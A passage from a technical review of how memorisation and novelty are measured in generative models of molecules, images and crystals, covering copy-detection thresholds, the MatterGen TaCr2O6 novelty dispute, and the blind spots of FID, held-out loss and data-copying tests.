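To see how much this can matter, suppose a model has partly memorised its training set. It spreads half of its probability evenly over 1,000 training molecules and the other half over a million new ones, so each training molecule is 1,000 times as likely as each new one. For simplicity, apply the temperature to whole molecules instead of tokens. The ratio of new molecules to copies is then

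$$1000 \times 1000^{-1/\tau}.$$

Novelty is 0.15 at a temperature of 0.8, 0.50 at 1 and 0.80 at 1.25, although the model has memorised the same amount in all three cases.

Raising the temperature also makes mistakes more common, so some of the extra novelty in a real model would come from worse molecules. *Llamol* uses a temperature of 0.8 throughout, to keep the output close to the learned distribution without following it too strictly. *Beyond Flat Walks* uses a temperature of 1 but allows only the five most likely tokens at each step, which also favours likely output. Novelty scores from papers with different sampling settings are not directly comparable.

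### Scoring only the new samples

Copies of training molecules may improve a model's fit, so *Beyond Flat Walks* removes them from the generated samples and measures the fit again for all five of its molecule collections. It also scores a random sample of training molecules, which shows how well a model that only copied its training data would do.

The paper compares ways of writing a molecule as a sequence for a small transformer. The *flat* method takes one walk through the atoms. The *grouped* methods divide the atoms into clusters and write out one cluster at a time. During training, the software shuffles the order either only within each cluster or throughout the molecule.

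The clearest case is a collection of macrocycles (molecules that contain a large ring) with 27,392 training examples. The table gives the ChemNet distance from held-out molecules, first for all valid samples and then for only the new ones.

| Method | Novelty | Distance, all samples | Distance, new samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.999 | 2.71 | 2.88 |
| Grouped, shuffled within clusters | 0.658 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
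| Grouped, shuffled throughout | 0.967 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Sample of training molecules | 0 | 0.73 | none are new |

Copying explains only a small part of the first grouped method's advantage in fit over the flat method. About a third of its valid molecules were copies, but its new molecules alone were still less than half as far from the held-out data as the flat method's. Shuffling throughout the molecule removed most of the copies but made the fit somewhat worse.

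Copying mattered more on COCONUT, a collection of natural products. The first grouped method's distance was 53% lower than the flat method's across all samples, but only 35% lower across new ones.

Removing copies cannot explain all of the changes between the two evaluations. The flat method's distance on macrocycles rose from 2.71 to 2.88, although only about one in a thousand of its molecules was a copy. On the GuacaMol data, 99.6% of the molecules from the method that shuffles throughout were new, yet the average similarity to the nearest held-out molecule fell from 0.445 for all samples to 0.337 for new ones. Removing the other 0.4% could not have lowered the average below about 0.443, even if every copy had been identical to a held-out molecule. The evaluations must therefore differ in some other way, so small changes between them are weak evidence about copying. Each method was also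 trained only once, so the paper's error bars do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Removing exact copies leaves near-copies in. AddCarbon would keep its good ChemNet score, because all of its molecules are new. Comparing new samples with held-out molecules does not solve this either, because training molecules can closely resemble held-out ones. In the macrocycle collection, the average similarity between a training molecule and its nearest held-out molecule was 0.718, out of a maximum of 1. The new molecules from the first grouped method averaged 0.577. The model could have reached that similarity by learning what macrocycles look like or by making small changes to training molecules.

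## How close to a training example must a sample be to count as a copy?

Exact matching does not work for photographs. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values. Suppose a model reproduces a training photograph but gets each value slightly wrong one time in a thousand. No viewer would notice, yet only 0.999<sup>3072</sup>, or about 5%, of these copies would match the original exactly, and the other 95% would count as novel. The same problem arises for crystals, because atomic positions are continuous.

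### Distance to the nearest training image

The simplest test finds the training image closest to a sample *x*,

$$d_1(x) = \min_i \|x - x_i\|,$$

and calls the sample a copy if this distance is below some threshold τ. The distance is usually Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to what people see.

When images are compared pixel by pixel, a plain grey image can be closer to the original than a shifted copy is. For example, an image might have alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1. Shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white, so every pixel changes by 1. A mid-grey image differs from the original by only 0.5 at each pixel.

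In *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015), shifting a photograph by two pixels was enough to change which training image was nearest, although the picture looked almost the same. A larger training set makes this change more likely. A model that only stored shifted training images would therefore pass the common check of printing samples beside their nearest neighbours.

A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but it also flags more images that aren't copies. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel of a photograph by 0.2 produces a root-mean-square difference of 0.2 from the original. Two white images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with a black 4-by-4 square in a different, non-overlapping place, differ at only 32 of 1,024 pixels, which gives a root-mean-square difference of 0.18. Any threshold loose enough to catch the brightened photograph would therefore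 also count one of these images as a copy of the other.

### Comparing the two nearest training images

A common alternative compares the nearest training image with the second nearest, at distance $d_2$. The sample counts as a copy if

$$d_1 < \tfrac{1}{3}\,d_2.$$

The advantage is that the threshold adapts to the data. Two plain images with small squares are close together, but other images of that kind are about as close, so the ratio stays near 1. Bonnaire and colleagues used this kind of ratio to count copied faces.

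New samples can still fail the test by chance. Suppose training examples are scattered evenly around a sample and can vary in *d* independent directions. The nearest example is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second nearest. A ball with a third of that radius has $3^{-d}$ of the volume, so the chance of a false alarm is 11% for two directions, 0.4% for five and 0.002% for ten. Chance matters little for faces, which vary in many ways, but it could matter for simple diagrams or logos. Running the test on held-out images measures the false-alarm rate directly.

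Duplicates in the training set are a bigger problem. If the set contains the same photograph twice and a model generates a near-copy at distance 1 from both, then $d_1 = d_2$ and the sample passes, even if every other photograph is at distance 100. Yet models are most prone to copy duplicated images, according to *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025). Duplicates are also common in some datasets. *All that structure matches does not glitter* found that only about 40% of the structures in carbon-24, a popular collection of carbon crystals, are unique.

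Removing duplicates before the test solves the problem for exact repeats. For near-duplicates, someone first has to decide how close two training images must be to count as the same.

### Similarity in a feature space

Instead of comparing pixels, software can compare lists of numbers, called features, that a neural network computes from each image. Copy-detection networks learn to give similar features to an image and its cropped, shifted or recoloured versions. If φ(*x*) stands for the features of *x*, the sample counts as a copy when

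$$\max_i \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x_i)\|} > 0.6,$$

which is the cut-off that Marion and Wu used. The left-hand side is the cosine similarity, and its maximum value is 1.

This handles small shifts and repeated training images, because a match with either duplicate is enough. It can wrongly flag two photographs of the same building that different tourists took from the same spot.

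A cut-off chosen for one feature space means little in another. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) used features from CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, to compare samples with the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. The average similarity to the nearest training image was 0.850 for generated images and 0.890 for real images held out of training. With these features, a cut-off of 0.6 would class the typical held-out image as a copy.

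The paper concludes from these averages that its model is not memorising. They are good evidence against widespread copying but weak evidence against rare copies. If 1% of the samples were perfect copies and the rest averaged 0.850, the overall average would rise by only 0.0015. Generated images may also score below held-out ones because of visible flaws, which would be a failure of fidelity. Comparing the shares of generated and held-out images that score above a high cut-off would be more informative than comparing averages.

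### Copying part of an image

A model can also copy one part of a picture and invent the rest. Ross et al. cite earlier work, including 2023 papers by Somepalli et al. and Carlini et al., in which image models reproduced brand identities, scene layouts and entire images. Somepalli et al. found that some generated images shared only a layout, a style or an object with a training image.

A simple calculation shows how easily such images escape. Suppose all unrelated images are a distance *D* apart, and the differences are spread evenly over the picture. A sample takes a fraction *c* of its area from one training image, and the rest is new. Its distance from that image is

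$$D\sqrt{1-c},$$

while every other training image is about *D* away. The one-third rule therefore catches the sample only if *c* is above 8/9. For the feature test, assume that each part of the picture contributes equally to the features and that unrelated parts have no similarity. The cosine similarity is then simply *c*.

| Share of the image copied | Distance to source, relative to other images | Caught by the one-third rule | Caught by a 0.6 similarity cut-off |
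|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.87 | no | no |
| 50% | 0.71 | no | no |
| 75% | 0.50 | no | yes |
| 90% | 0.32 | yes | yes |

Real features are not this simple, but the calculation suggests that a model could pass both tests with an exact copy of a real person's face on a new background, if the face filled half the frame.

Ross and colleagues propose defining a copy by the number of independent ways in which an image can change while remaining something the model would generate, rather than by its distance from a training example. They call this number the *local intrinsic dimension*. It is zero for an exact copy, and small but not zero if the model always reproduces the same layout but varies the colours. In their example from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, the samples have the same layout as a training image but are far from it in pixel distance.

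The definition separates two causes of copying:

- **Overfitting.** The model allows less variation around an image than the true distribution does. More training data or a better model can help.
- **The data.** The true distribution itself allows little variation. A photograph that appears thousands of times is an example, and so is a prompt that names a particular painting. Even a model that had learned the distribution perfectly would reproduce these images, so the remedy is to change the data, for instance by removing duplicates.

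Copying of the second kind is not memorisation if the word means producing copies more often than fresh draws from the true distribution would. That definition is the right one for judging whether a model has generalised, but the copying is still a problem for the person in the photograph, and comparing the model's fit on training and held-out data would not reveal it.

Estimates of the dimension predicted memorisation in experiments ranging from two-dimensional toy data to Stable Diffusion, and they do not require searching billions of training images. But simple pictures also have a low dimension, so a low value alone does not prove that a model has overfitted.

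Kaiser and Kollmann look for a weaker influence of the training set than copying. During generation, they measure the average similarity between the model's current guess at the finished image and the 20 nearest training images of the same class. They then subtract the same average for held-out images. The difference grew with longer training and larger models, even though similarity to the held-out images did not fall. The guesses were becoming both more realistic and more biased towards the training set, which a count of finished copies could easily miss.

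### Is a mosaic of training patches new?

The hardest case to judge is a mosaic in which every patch comes from some training image but the whole picture matches none. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli's patch model, described earlier, can produce such images.

Suppose each quarter of a picture comes from a different training image. By the calculation above, its distance from each of the four sources is 0.87*D*. The ratio of its distances to the two nearest training images is therefore 1, and the sample passes every whole-image test although all of its pixels are copied. With 32,768 training images there are about 10<sup>18</sup> such combinations, of which only 32,768 are training images. Most would have obvious seams, so this count doesn't measure how many good images can be made this way.

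Whether a mosaic is new depends on the size of its patches. Any photograph of a blue sky shares small patches with many others, so a match is evidence of copying only if the patch is distinctive. The patch model suggests that a patch carrying *b* bits of information will match an unrelated image with a probability of roughly 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. Among 32,768 images, a 10-bit patch should have about 32 accidental matches, so a mosaic of such patches is new in any useful sense. A 25-bit patch should have only about 0.001, so a match is good evidence of copying. A mosaic that contains a recognisable face from a training image is partly a copy.

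### Stable, unique and novel crystals

A crystal consists of a small box of atoms, the *unit cell*, repeated in every direction. A generator produces the shape of the box and the element and coordinates of each atom. The same crystal can be described in many ways, since rotating the box, moving its corner or doubling its length to hold two copies of the atoms leaves the material unchanged.

Researchers usually evaluate crystal generators by the share of samples that are stable, unique and novel (*SUN*), which is VUN with stability in place of validity. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, used this measure for MatterGen, Microsoft's diffusion model for crystals. They first used quantum-mechanical calculations to move each sample's atoms into a low-energy arrangement. They counted the resulting structure as stable if its energy was no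 more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the *convex hull*, the lowest energy that any combination of known materials with the same overall composition can reach.

By this standard, 75% of the structures were stable, and 61% were novel compared with a reference collection of nearly a million. The share of unique structures fell from 100% of the first 1,000 to 52% of 10 million.

How many generated crystals count as novel or unique depends on the tolerance of the program that compares their structures. The standard program, from the pymatgen library, by default allows cell lengths to differ by 20%, angles by 5 degrees and atom positions by 0.3 times the average spacing between atoms. In a typical metal oxide, two structures can therefore match even if an atom's position differs by about 0.67 ångströms, more than the radius of a hydrogen atom.

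Any tolerance of this kind can also make uniqueness ambiguous. For example, three crystals might differ only in the position of one atom, which is at 0, 0.5 or 1.0 ångströms. With a tolerance of 0.67, the middle crystal matches both of the others, but they do not match each other. Software that starts with the middle crystal and removes its matches will count one distinct crystal, while software that starts with the first will count two.

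Many real crystals have *compositional disorder*, meaning that two elements share the same set of positions at random. MatterGen can generate only ordered crystals, with a definite element at each position, so it can produce many ordered versions of one disordered material. Pymatgen's standard matcher treats these versions as different materials.

Zeni and colleagues wrote a matcher that checks whether similar elements could be swapping places. When the same samples were rescored with this matcher, novelty fell from 68% to 61% and uniqueness from 86% to 80% in a set of one million. In a search for strongly magnetic materials, the number of stable, unique and novel (SUN) structures fell from 248 to 59.

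### Was TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub> a new material?

Zeni and colleagues also tried to make four of MatterGen's proposals in the laboratory and succeeded with one, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub>. In the product, the two metals shared their positions at random instead of following the proposed order. Microsoft's January 2025 announcement, *MatterGen*, called the material novel and mentioned the disorder as a caveat.

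Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that chemists had known the material since 1971. The known compound, TaCrO<sub>4</sub>, has equal amounts of the two metals, also in random positions. After Juelsholt rotated its published structure by 90 degrees, the oxygen atoms were in the same places as in the supposedly new material, to within measurement error, and the cell dimensions differed by less than 1%.

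Juelsholt then reanalysed the X-ray data. The original analysis had assigned the atoms no thermal vibration, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. With realistic vibration, tantalum occupied about 43% of the metal positions, closer to the 50% in the old compound than to the 33% MatterGen had proposed. Juelsholt warns that this figure could also be wrong, because the published account does not describe the instrument in enough detail.

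The new matcher most likely missed this because it never compared the two structures. The disordered TaCrO<sub>4</sub> was in the reference collection, but the software compared a sample with a disordered material only if the proportions of each element agreed to within 10%. TaCrO<sub>4</sub> has 50% more tantalum per metal position than the proposal.

The paper's claim that the compound was in MatterGen's training data needs qualifying. The disordered entry was in the collection used to check novelty, while the training data contained three *ordered* versions of TaCrO<sub>4</sub> with the same basic framework. One sample is not enough to tell whether MatterGen altered one of these or learned more generally which metals form such oxides.

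Much of the dispute is about what counts as a material. Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported this exact ratio of tantalum to chromium, but the two metals can mix in a continuous range of proportions, so counting each proportion as new would allow an unlimited number of discoveries. Juelsholt would make an exception for a mixture with unusually good properties, but TaCrO<sub>4</sub> resists compression slightly better than this one, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169.

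Others have sided with Juelsholt. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) treats the case as evidence that disorder is still difficult for generators, even with a matcher designed for it. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, go further than Juelsholt and state that chemists made a disordered form of TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub> itself in 1971. Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publication. Microsoft's announcement, which came out before the criticism, described the matcher as only an initial solution to the problem of disorder.

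Apart from this compound and some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already identified as probable versions of disordered materials, Juelsholt found no known compounds among MatterGen's published structures. Zeni and colleagues themselves found that another of their four laboratory candidates, Cr<sub>2</sub>MoO<sub>6</sub>, was already in the scientific literature. The software had classified it as novel because the reference collection lacked it.

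Di Gianluca and colleagues show how much a stricter definition matters. They tried to make 34 compounds that large databases listed as stable or nearly stable, and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three met both conditions. Ten others formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and three were known compounds that the initial database checks had missed. The candidates came from databases rather than a generator, but a generator's novelty score relies on similar databases.

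### A continuous score for crystals

A yes-or-no match treats a crystal just outside the tolerance as no less new than one that resembles nothing in the training set. Hagemann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Transport Novelty Distance*, replace the match with a penalty that depends on distance. Lower scores are better, and the calculation has three steps:

1. A neural network turns each crystal into 32 numbers. It learns to give the same numbers to rotated, shifted and enlarged descriptions of one crystal, and different numbers to different crystals.
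2. Software pairs the generated crystals with training crystals so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. This is an *optimal transport* problem.
3. The score is the average penalty over all pairs, where a pair at distance *x* receives

$$\omega(x) = \begin{cases} M(\tau - x) & \text{if } x < \tau,\\ x-\tau & \text{if } x \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

Pairs closer than τ count as memorisation. For pairs farther apart, the distance beyond τ counts as poor quality. If τ = 1 and *M* = 9, an exact copy receives a penalty of 9, a crystal at distance 1 receives none, and one at distance 3 receives a penalty of 2.

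The pairing also exposes mode collapse. Suppose the training set has two points, 0 and 10, and a model generates 0 twice. Both samples are exact copies of their nearest neighbour. But each training point can have only one partner, so one sample must pair with 10 and receives a large quality penalty.

Hagemann and colleagues choose τ so that a simple distance threshold reproduces the one-third rule as well as possible on their data. To set *M*, they split the training set in two and pair the halves. They assume that τ is the ideal threshold for two sets of real crystals, so that a tiny change in τ should leave the score the same. Raising τ slightly adds *M* times the change for every pair below the threshold and subtracts the change for every pair above it, so

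$$M = \frac{P(x > \tau)}{P(x \le \tau)}.$$

If 10% of the pairs are closer than τ, *M* is 9. Hagemann and colleagues call the choice of τ purely heuristic. It also has the same problem with duplicates as the one-third rule.

They tested the score on MP-20, a collection of crystals with up to 20 atoms per cell, using held-out crystals in place of a model's output. The score started at 0.57 and rose almost linearly as they replaced held-out crystals with training crystals. It also rose when they distorted the cells or swapped elements at random, but it did not change when they described the same crystals with larger cells. Small random movements of the atoms slightly lowered, and so improved, the score, because the penalty for memorisation fell faster than the penalty for poor quality rose.

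Another test used a collection of crystals in which researchers had replaced atoms one at a time with chemically similar elements. The memorisation penalty was negligible after a single replacement. The network had learned to treat any change of element as a new material, so a crystal version of AddCarbon, the program that adds one carbon atom to a training molecule, would probably escape the penalty. The test is not conclusive, because many of the original crystals were probably missing from the MP-20 training set.

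Hagemann and colleagues then scored 10,000 crystals from each of six generators. Chemeleon appeared to memorise the most. CDVAE, the oldest, had the worst score because its crystals were far from the real ones. ADiT had the best score and did better than the held-out crystals, while MatterGen did slightly worse than the held-out crystals.

A generator should not be able to score better than real, unseen crystals, so ADiT's score suggests a weakness in the measure. Hagemann and colleagues suspect that ADiT produces near-copies that are different enough to avoid a heavy penalty. The formula allows this because the ideal sample is exactly τ away from a training crystal. They advise against using the score as a training objective because a generator could learn to exploit this weakness.

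## Can FID or held-out loss reveal copying?

Searching a training set for copies is slow, and the result depends on a threshold. Researchers usually track held-out loss and FID, which compares generated images with real ones, during training, but neither reliably reveals copying. A model that only copies can have an excellent FID, and held-out loss can keep improving while a model's samples become more like its training images.

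### How FID works

To compute FID, a network called Inception-v3 first turns each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. Software then calculates the mean μ of the features and their covariance Σ (how much each feature varies, alone and together with the others) for the generated images *g* and the real images *r*:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right).$$

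With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. No term in the formula depends on whether an individual image is a copy.

A large training set has nearly the same mean and covariance as the true distribution, so copies of it get a good FID. Suppose FID uses one feature, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected FID between *n* training examples and the true distribution is then about 1.5/*n*, or 0.00003 for 50,000 examples. A model that never copies but whose mean is off by 0.05 has an FID of 0.0025, about 80 times worse.

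The same thing happens with real images. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, point out that FID on CIFAR-10 normally compares 50,000 samples with the 50,000 training images, so a program that returned each training image once would score a perfect 0. Copies of the training set scored better than the best generators even when FID was computed against held-out images.

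In *Metrics that matter* (2025), a study of medical images, FID improved as more training images leaked into the generated set. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) reports the same for sets of brain and body scans made to contain more duplicates.

FID also measures realism imperfectly. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, asked more than 1,000 people to tell real images from the output of 41 generators. On three of the four datasets, people most often mistook the output of diffusion models for real images, yet GANs often had a better FID. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a newer network that learned without labels, removed most of the disagreement between FID and human judgement. This change does not solve the problem of copying, because the formula is the same.

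### FID during training

Marion and Wu tracked distances to both training and test images while they trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10. They varied four settings and recorded the best sliced Wasserstein distance each model reached before it began to copy. This distance projects the features onto many lines and measures how far one distribution must move to match the other.

| Change | Start of copying | Best distance before copying |
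|---|---|---|
| More training images (2,048 to 16,384) | later | better |
| Larger network (3 million to 201 million parameters) | earlier | better |
| Larger batches (16 to 128 images) | earlier | worse |
| Higher learning rate (0.00001 to 0.0004) | later, relative to the amount of training | better |

Larger networks produced better images but also started copying sooner, so good image quality does not mean that copying is far off. Once copying had begun, more training data slowed the growth in the share of copies, while batch size had almost no effect on it.

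In supervised learning, a gap between training and test performance is the usual sign of overfitting. Here, the distances to the training and test images stayed almost the same, even as the model went from making new images to making copies. Marion and Wu explain this with the triangle inequality, which for FID says that

$$\left|\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{train}}}-\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}_{\text{test}}}\right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(\text{train},\text{test})}.$$

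If the FID between the training and test images is 1 and a model scores 100 against the test images, its score against the training images must be between 81 and 121.

Jiralerspong and colleagues found a gap when they gradually replaced generated images with altered copies of training images. The gap mostly changed in the right direction, but it was small and erratic.

Marion and Wu also found that the distances from samples to the data fell, rose and then fell again, against both training and test images. In the middle phase, the samples were far from the data even though the training loss was low. They could not explain this pattern. Splitting the loss by noise level gave no sign that the network learned coarse features before fine ones, which was one possible explanation. The effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

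### Why FID sometimes gets worse when copying begins

The model that Favero and colleagues trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images had its best FID just before it began to copy. This does not contradict Marion and Wu's results, because a small training set represents the true distribution imperfectly. For example, a small set of face photos may contain too many smiles by chance, and a model that copies it will generate too many as well. Comparing the generated images with a large set of other images can reveal this error.

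In the one-feature example, copying adds about 1.5/*n* to the FID against unseen images. Bonnaire and colleagues used 10,000 test images as their reference, with training sets of 128 to 32,768 faces. Copying would add 0.012 for the smallest training set and 0.00005 for the largest. Two batches of 10,000 real examples would differ by about 0.0003 by chance, so the increase from copying would be obvious with the smallest training set but undetectable with the largest.

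Marion and Wu's smallest training set had 2,048 images and their test set had 5,120. The error from copying was probably small compared with the models' other errors. A larger reference set would make the copying error easier to detect, but a rise in FID would still be weak evidence of copying, because FID can also rise for the unexplained reason above.

### Precision and recall

FID combines realism and variety in one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. The usual version places a ball around each real image, extending to one of its nearest real neighbours. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside similar balls around the generated ones.

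Copies of a large training set do well on precision and recall, because they are as realistic and varied as real images. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, confirmed this for an earlier version of the two measures, using two-dimensional data and a model that places a small bell curve on each training point. Narrowing the bell curves turned a well-fitted model into a pure copier but hardly changed precision, recall or FID.

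*ROMS-IMLE* (2026), which introduces a one-step image generator, uses precision to measure realism and recall to measure coverage. It checks for copying separately by showing samples beside their nearest training images.

High precision does not guarantee realism either. *PALATE* (Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 generators on CIFAR-10. RESFLOW had the highest precision, 0.87, but the worst Fréchet distance and a recall of only 0.01. Its images may cluster in a crowded part of the feature space, where they can easily fall inside a ball around a real image.

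### What held-out loss detects

Held-out loss is the same denoising error that training reduces, measured on images the model did not train on. It rises once the network starts learning to pull images towards individual training examples, while training loss keeps falling. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, the rise began some time before the first copies appeared, so held-out loss gave an early warning.

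It is much less sensitive to occasional copying. Suppose a model copies a training example with probability *c* and otherwise samples perfectly from the true distribution. Its probability for each unseen example is 1 − *c* times the correct value, so its average negative log-probability on unseen data rises by

$$-\ln(1-c).$$

Copying adds only 0.01 nats per image to the held-out loss if 1% of samples are copies, and 0.69 nats if half of them are. The total loss for a small colour photograph is typically several thousand nats, so a slightly better fit elsewhere would easily hide the copying.

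### Models that drift towards their training data

Held-out loss can also miss a weaker influence of the training data. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 greyscale faces from CelebA. They generated 512 faces with each model from the same random noise, then compared all 105 pairs of models as Favero and colleagues had compared one pair.

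The models generated increasingly similar faces until about epoch 620, when nearly every pair looked the same. The faces then began to diverge, although held-out loss kept falling until about epoch 1,333. By then, some pairs were visibly different, and some faces resembled the nearest image in their own model's training set. Yet the average share of copies under the one-third rule stayed below 0.001 at every checkpoint.

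Two networks can diverge because they make different random errors, so divergence alone does not prove that the training images were responsible. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore gave pairs of models the same noisy photographs and compared their outputs. Early in training, the difference between the outputs did not depend on whether a photograph came from one model's training set or from neither. After the faces began to diverge, the outputs differed by different amounts for the two kinds of photograph, whereas random errors would have affected both kinds equally.

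Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this phase *biased generalisation*. The model is still getting better at denoising unseen images, but its samples are becoming closer to its training data than fresh draws from the true distribution would be.

### A check with artificial data

Nobody knows the true distribution of faces, so the researchers repeated the experiment with strings of 16 symbols from an artificial grammar. This grammar closely resembles the one Favero and colleagues used, except that some rules are more likely than others. Software can calculate the best possible denoiser for this grammar exactly.

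In one experiment, transformers were trained on 12,000 strings from a grammar. Each generated string was compared with its closest training string, as was each fresh string from the same grammar. The two sets of similarities matched best well before held-out loss reached its minimum. After that, the generated strings were closer to the training data than the fresh strings were.

In another test, they added noise to a string and let the model remove it. At the earlier checkpoint, the model recovered training strings and unseen strings equally well. At the minimum of held-out loss, it recovered both better than before, but it was clearly better on the training strings.

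In the proposed mechanism, which extends the idea of partial generalisation, a network first learns the simpler patterns that its data can support, then fills in the rest with an approximation that depends on its particular training examples. This approximation is still better than none, so held-out loss falls while the bias grows. The biased phase was longer with 5,000 training strings and negligible with 70,000, as expected under this explanation.

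A small bias can also cost very little on unseen data. Suppose a noisy string is equally likely to have had an A or a B in some position, and the training set happens to contain the version with A. The best guess is 50% for each. If the model instead gives A a probability of 0.5 + ε, then for small ε

$$\text{training loss falls by about } 2\varepsilon, \qquad \text{held-out loss rises by about } 2\varepsilon^2.$$

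With ε = 0.1, training loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, while held-out loss rises only from 0.69 to 0.71. A small improvement elsewhere would be enough to keep the overall held-out loss falling.

The effect also occurs without a neural network. The researchers tested a simple program that picks a training string at random and changes some of its symbols. Even at the rate of changes that gave the lowest held-out loss, its output was too close to the training strings.

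### Does memorisation come after generalisation?

Bonnaire and colleagues describe generalisation and memorisation as successive phases. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) takes the same view and recommends early stopping to prevent memorisation. Garnier-Brun and colleagues argue that the two can coexist, because a model can improve on unseen data while becoming more dependent on its training examples.

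Most of the disagreement is about what counts as memorisation. The face experiments produced almost no near-copies at the minimum of held-out loss, which supports the idea of successive phases if memorisation means near-copying. But if any excess similarity to the training data counts, memorisation began much earlier. Stopping at the minimum is therefore a reasonable way to avoid obvious copies, though the model may still be biased towards the people in its training set. These experiments used small models and small images, so it is unclear how much the bias matters in large systems.

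Comparing models trained on separate data is a useful way to find this bias, but requires at least two training runs and enough data to split between them.

### The data-copying test

Meehan and colleagues designed a test that needs only one model. It measures the distance from each generated sample to the nearest training example, and does the same for held-out examples. If the generated samples tend to be closer to the training data than the held-out examples are, the test indicates copying.

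Suppose three generated samples are at distances 1, 2 and 4 from their nearest training examples, and three held-out examples are at distances 3, 5 and 6. Of the nine possible pairs, only one has the generated sample farther away (4 against 3). A model that matched the true distribution would average 4.5. For *m* generated samples and *h* held-out examples, with *U* such pairs, the test statistic is

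$$Z_U=\frac{U-mh/2}{\sqrt{mh(m+h+1)/12}}.$$

Here it is −1.5, which is weak evidence because the sample is so small. With 100 examples of each kind and the same proportion of pairs, it would be −9.5. The formula assumes more than 20 examples of each kind.

A model may copy some kinds of image and do badly on others, and the two effects could cancel out in the overall result. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into clusters, apply the test to each, and average the results into a score called *C<sub>T</sub>*. For one generator of handwritten digits, the statistic was −8.54 in one cluster and +3.30 in another. This version needs many held-out examples. ImageNet had only 50 test images for each type of object, so they could use just three clusters.

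A more serious problem is that the scores hardly changed when Stein and colleagues later replaced the training set with test images that the models had never seen, so the test was mostly measuring something other than memorisation. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* also found that the score's starting value varied widely between datasets, which makes it hard to set a common threshold.

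Majhi and Bagchi (2026) show how a model can fail the test without copying in *The Null Is the Hard Part*. They drew real data from a ten-dimensional bell curve and samples from one 0.7 times as wide. The narrower model had never seen the training data but scored −9.8. Its samples were near the centre of the distribution, where they were close to both training and held-out examples.

### Shuffling the training and held-out images

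Majhi and Bagchi's remedy is to test whether a model prefers its training images to other real images. Their procedure can use many different measures. With a count of near-copies, it works as follows:

1. Count the samples that are very close to a training image, and subtract the number that are very close to a held-out image.
2. Mix the two sets of real images, label half of them "training" at random, and repeat the count. Do this 199 times.
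3. Add 1 to the number of shuffles that gave a result at least as high as the real one, and divide by 200.

If the resulting *p*-value is below 0.05, the preference for training images is unlikely to be chance. A narrow distribution no longer causes a false alarm, because it brings the samples closer to both sets.

One study tried several measures on 29 image generators. Four generators clearly copied, with at least a fifth of their samples close to a training image. Another 24 produced at most six copies in 500 samples, and one was borderline.

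| Test | Copiers detected (of 4) | Non-copiers flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data-copying test | 4 | 10 |
| Data-copying statistic, with shuffling | 4 | 5 |
| Share of samples nearest to a training image, with shuffling | 4 | 7 |
| Count of near-copies, with shuffling | 4 | 0 |

Most of the flags in the second and third rows may be correct. About one of the 24 models should fail by chance, but the other flagged models may have produced samples biased towards their training data without copying it, as Garnier-Brun and colleagues' models did. The choice of measure therefore depends on whether the aim is to detect copies or any influence of the training set.

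Counting near-copies was also more sensitive to rare copying than measuring the share of samples nearest to a training image. When Majhi and Bagchi added ten copies to a batch of 500 samples, the count detected them in every trial. The share became reliable only with about 50 copies.

The guarantee holds only if the held-out images are a random part of the same collection. No such set exists for Stable Diffusion, so Majhi and Bagchi tested individual images instead. They compared 61 images that the model was known to reproduce with 300 that it had not memorised. They generated pictures from each image's caption and measured their typical similarity to the original. They confirmed 36 of the 61 while keeping the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. The model appeared to copy some of the others only occasionally, which a typical similarity can miss.

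### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues tried to combine realism, variety and novelty in one score, Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD). The calculation has four steps:

1. A network such as DINOv2 turns every image into features.
2. Software centres a bell curve on each generated image.
3. It adjusts the width of each curve to give the training images the highest possible probability.
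4. It measures how much probability the curves give to held-out images. Less probability means a higher, and so worse, score.

A copied image gets a very narrow curve, because a narrow curve gives the matching training image a high probability. In one dimension, the best width for a curve fitted to a single point is the distance from the curve's centre to that point. If a generated image is 0.01 away from a training image, its curve is about 0.01 wide and gives almost no probability to a held-out image at distance 1. Copies therefore contribute almost nothing to the fit on held-out images.

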